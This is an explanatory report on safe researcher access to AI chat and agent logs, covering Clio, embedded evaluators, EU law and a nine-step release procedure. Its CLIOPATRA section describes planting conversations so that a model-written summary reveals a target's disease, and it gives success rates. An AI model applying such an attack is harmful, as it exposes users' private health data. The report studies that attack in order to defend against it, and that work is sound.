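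The Scottish Longitudinal Study combines two tiers. Researchers must visit a safe setting to use the real records, so the study gives them synthetic data on which to write and debug their code beforehand. They then run the code on the real records and publish only those results. A flaw in the synthetic data may waste their time, but it shouldn't affect the published findings. This would suit AI safety research well, because the final analysis would still include the rare cases that synthesis tends to lose.

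### Reporting on groups of conversations

The closest equivalent at an AI company is Anthropic Insights, originally called Clio. Outside researchers never enter the environment. They submit questions, Anthropic runs them on real conversations, and the researchers receive descriptions of groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
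2. A program groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Private details include facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. An example run of Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats, it reconstructed their known topics with 94% accuracy. Because Clio groups conversations by their content instead of using a list of topics, it can also reveal misuse that nobody had thought to count. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines.

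Tamkin and colleagues had difficulty applying differential privacy or k-anonymity to written summaries, so they relied on the layers instead. When they audited the result on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the groups.

In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations this way. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, as researchers in Scotland do with synthetic data. But WildChat users chat more casually than Claude users, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Synthetic chats modelled on Claude's own traffic might be better for practice, though Anthropic would have to test them for leaks.

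Errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault, however small, in every one. A safety researcher could easily mistake the result for evidence of widespread failure.

Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. Anthropic then gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The specialists identified none, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had survived in the description. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

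### An attack with planted conversations

Minimum group sizes protect people only if the other members of the group are real. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attacker who plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the summary reveal the target's disease. The test used a local copy of Clio and 100 invented medical chats as targets, each mixed with 1,000 conversations from WildChat.

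When the attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, the basic attack found the right disease for 34% of targets when Claude models ran the system and 71% when Qwen models did. A language model that guessed from the same facts without the summaries was right 22% of the time. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary named a disease, gave no answer for 83% of targets with Claude models but was right about all the others.

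The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. It exposed 2% of the targets in a test with 100,000 conversations, Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms. The main tests left out Clio's final check, but Annamalai and colleagues examined it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers such an attack far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial College audit did not account for this.

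Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic randomly samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million. The target's chat has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. An attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample would have to plant about 19,600, and the target's chat would still usually be missing. Sampling therefore protects most individual targets well, though less so if the target has hundreds of relevant chats. Raising the minimum group size makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker can supply the extra accounts needed to reach the minimum.

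Annamalai and colleagues contrast Clio with Urania, a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds no matter how many conversations an attacker plants, but the noise Urania adds also hides rare kinds of misuse. A developer could reasonably use a system like Urania for summaries it publishes, and one like Clio for summaries it shares with approved researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

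### Evaluators inside the company

Some questions about an agent's conduct require the original log. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It has therefore given six METR researchers access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) states that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data.

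OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. The table applies the Five Safes to those terms and to the Anthropic Insights pilot.

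| Question | Anthropic Insights pilot | Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed each study | The two sides agreed to examine OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Safe people | Three groups that Anthropic already knew and trusted | OpenAI approves each member of the team |
| Safe settings | Conversations stay on Anthropic's servers | Staff work on site with OpenAI's devices |
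| Safe data | Researchers receive only group descriptions and counts | Staff can read many transcripts of training and test runs |
| Safe outputs | Anthropic's staff check every group description | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

Both arrangements have safeguards in every row, but the last row differs from its equivalent in health research. Staff who check a hospital's outputs are protecting patients, while an AI company's reviewers are also protecting its trade secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers, though METR could disclose that this had happened. Developers should mark privacy redactions separately from commercial ones, so that readers can tell whom each one protects. Transluce's published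 terms don't mention personal data in the transcripts.

Working on site also avoids creating extra copies that someone could steal. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

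### Whether EU law requires access

Developers set up all these programmes voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. To be designated, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections.

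An ordinary chatbot doesn't fit the Act's definition of an online platform, because it doesn't spread users' content to the public. But a chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. Even if researchers gain a right to data about that feature, the right probably won't cover red-team data or logs of internal tests.

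The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, but it gives researchers no general right to read conversations. Access to most of the material that safety researchers want therefore still depends on the developer.

### A release procedure in nine steps

AI developers could combine the health tiers with the tests designed for text:

1. **State the purpose.** The developer writes down the research question and checks whether counts or group summaries would answer it. If so, no transcripts need to leave the company.
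2. **List the people at risk.** The list should cover users or testers, people they mention, outsiders an agent contacted, and real people who might resemble an invented one. For each group, the developer notes what a colleague or relative would already know.
3. **Ask for consent where possible.** Participants should be able to choose between publication, restricted research and no sharing. For its interviews since March 2026, Anthropic says that it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices participants make during the session. A participant can't consent for a brother or a colleague, so the remaining steps still apply to the people they mention.
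4. **Choose the form of data.** The developer picks the least revealing form that serves the purpose. If it publishes synthetic records, it should also follow the advice of Raab and colleagues to put the word "synthetic" in the file name and in every column name. Transcripts need a label on each conversation, because people share single chats.
5. **Set a threshold.** The developer does this before seeing any test results, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit them.
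6. **Plant canaries.** These must go into the source data before editing or synthesis begins. For full synthesis, the developer repeats some of them as often as its most active contributors repeat themselves. For surrogate substitution, invented names of each type show how many the software misses.
7. **Attack the result.** At least three current search-enabled agents try to identify people, and a transcript fails if any agent succeeds. One agent is not enough, because agents differ widely in how many speakers they identify, as Li and colleagues found. The developer should also give the agents facts that an acquaintance would know, and count the wrong people they name.
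8. **Choose the access tier.** Data that passes can become public if the remaining risk is acceptable for its subject. Data that fails goes into a licensed extract or a secure environment, after a check against the Five Safes.
9. **Retest after release.** The developer repeats the attacks when much better agents appear and before opening the data to more people. It can withdraw access to a secure environment but can't recall a public file, so it should start with the stricter tier when in doubt.

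The 0.09 threshold for clinical trial data can't be applied to transcripts, because nobody can count matching transcripts. A developer could instead limit the share of transcripts in which agents identify someone. If the agents identify nobody in a random sample of n transcripts, the true rate for those agents is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 transcripts. At 50 cents per attempt, running three agents on all of them would cost $4,500.

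A re-identification rate of 0.1% could still mean 1,000 identifiable people in a release of a million conversations. For public releases of edited transcripts, it would be safer to try to re-identify people in every transcript and publish only those where the attempt fails. This limits public releases to collections small enough to test in full, which seems reasonable when publishing real people's words.

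Unlike outside researchers, the developer often knows who owns an account, so it can confirm in these tests whether an agent named the right person. Only a small team should have access to both the names and the transcripts.

### Three invented cases

Suppose 400 people submit 20,000 prompts to a red-teaming contest, and the developer wants to let others reproduce the attacks. The entry form asks for consent, and 300 people agree to anonymous publication. The developer keeps the wording of their prompts, replaces the names of private individuals, and removes the codes that link each person's prompts. It publishes at most 50 prompts per person so that a few prolific writers don't dominate the dataset.

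The search-enabled agents trace nine of the 300 people, mostly because those nine had posted the same prompts online. The developer withholds everything the nine wrote, since their writing style could link their other prompts to them. It shares attacks that still work on current models only with licensed researchers until it has fixed the weakness. It doesn't publish even rewritten versions of prompts from the 100 people who refused.

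Chats that a filter has flagged for self-harm need much stricter treatment. Suppose a developer has 30,000 of them and wants to measure how often its model replied badly, and to help others build better filters. Asking for consent during a crisis would hardly be meaningful, and asking months later might distress the person. Even revealing that someone's chat is in the collection would disclose something sensitive about them.

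The developer can publish the number of users who received a bad reply, with noise added at an epsilon of 1 per user. The noise would barely change a count in the hundreds. The developer can train filters on chats that a model generates from clinicians' scenarios, without using the real chats. Approved researchers who need to study rare failures can follow the Scottish procedure, writing their code with the generated chats and then running it on the real ones in a secure environment.

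No edited version of a real chat should leave that environment, even if every agent fails to identify the user, because a parent or partner might recognise a story that a web search couldn't trace.

Agent logs that contain real emails raise a different problem, because they include people who never agreed to the test. Suppose a volunteer lets an agent spend a week managing her mailbox, which holds emails from 1,500 other people, and the agent sends a confidential attachment to the wrong person. To judge the mistake, readers need to see how similar the intended and actual recipients' addresses were. Substitution software would have to preserve that similarity while changing the names in every address, signature and quoted reply.

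Embedded evaluators can read the original log on the developer's premises. For public release, the developer can invent a mailbox with two similarly named recipients and run the agent again on it. The developer can also plant a few canary correspondents in its copy of the real mailbox and check that none of their details appear in the invented one. It should also check that the invented correspondents don't match real people.

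If the agent makes the same mistake, the developer can publish the new log. If not, the developer can publish a short account of what happened and the evaluators' conclusions. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators, but that is better than exposing 1,500 people who never agreed to take part.

### Cost, independence and delay

Staff time is a stronger objection than computing costs, since a Clio run costs tens of dollars and the attack test described above costs a few thousand. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, partly because people had to review every output, and it doesn't yet know whether it can expand the programme. Small developers might not be able to carry out the procedure at all. They could share a secure environment, as UK government departments do through Administrative Data Research UK, although a shared collection would be a more attractive target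 for thieves.

A more serious objection is that developers would be judging themselves. Anthropic wrote the description of possible attackers that the Imperial College team worked from, and it had dismissed attacks with planted conversations as impractical. Outsiders should therefore help choose the attacks and the threshold, and the developer should publish the results even when a dataset fails. The developer would still control which logs anyone sees. As a partial remedy, Transluce will report what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

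Delays in access could make the research useless. Kokosi and colleagues report that getting access to UK government data can take months or years, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. Anthropic's pilot was faster. Its partnerships started in February 2026 and the first results appeared in August, but even six months is too long to wait after a serious incident.

Developers can shorten the wait for access by approving evaluators and common types of study in advance, and can give researchers synthetic files in the meantime. After an incident, approved evaluators can read the original log immediately, while the developer prepares a version for wider release.
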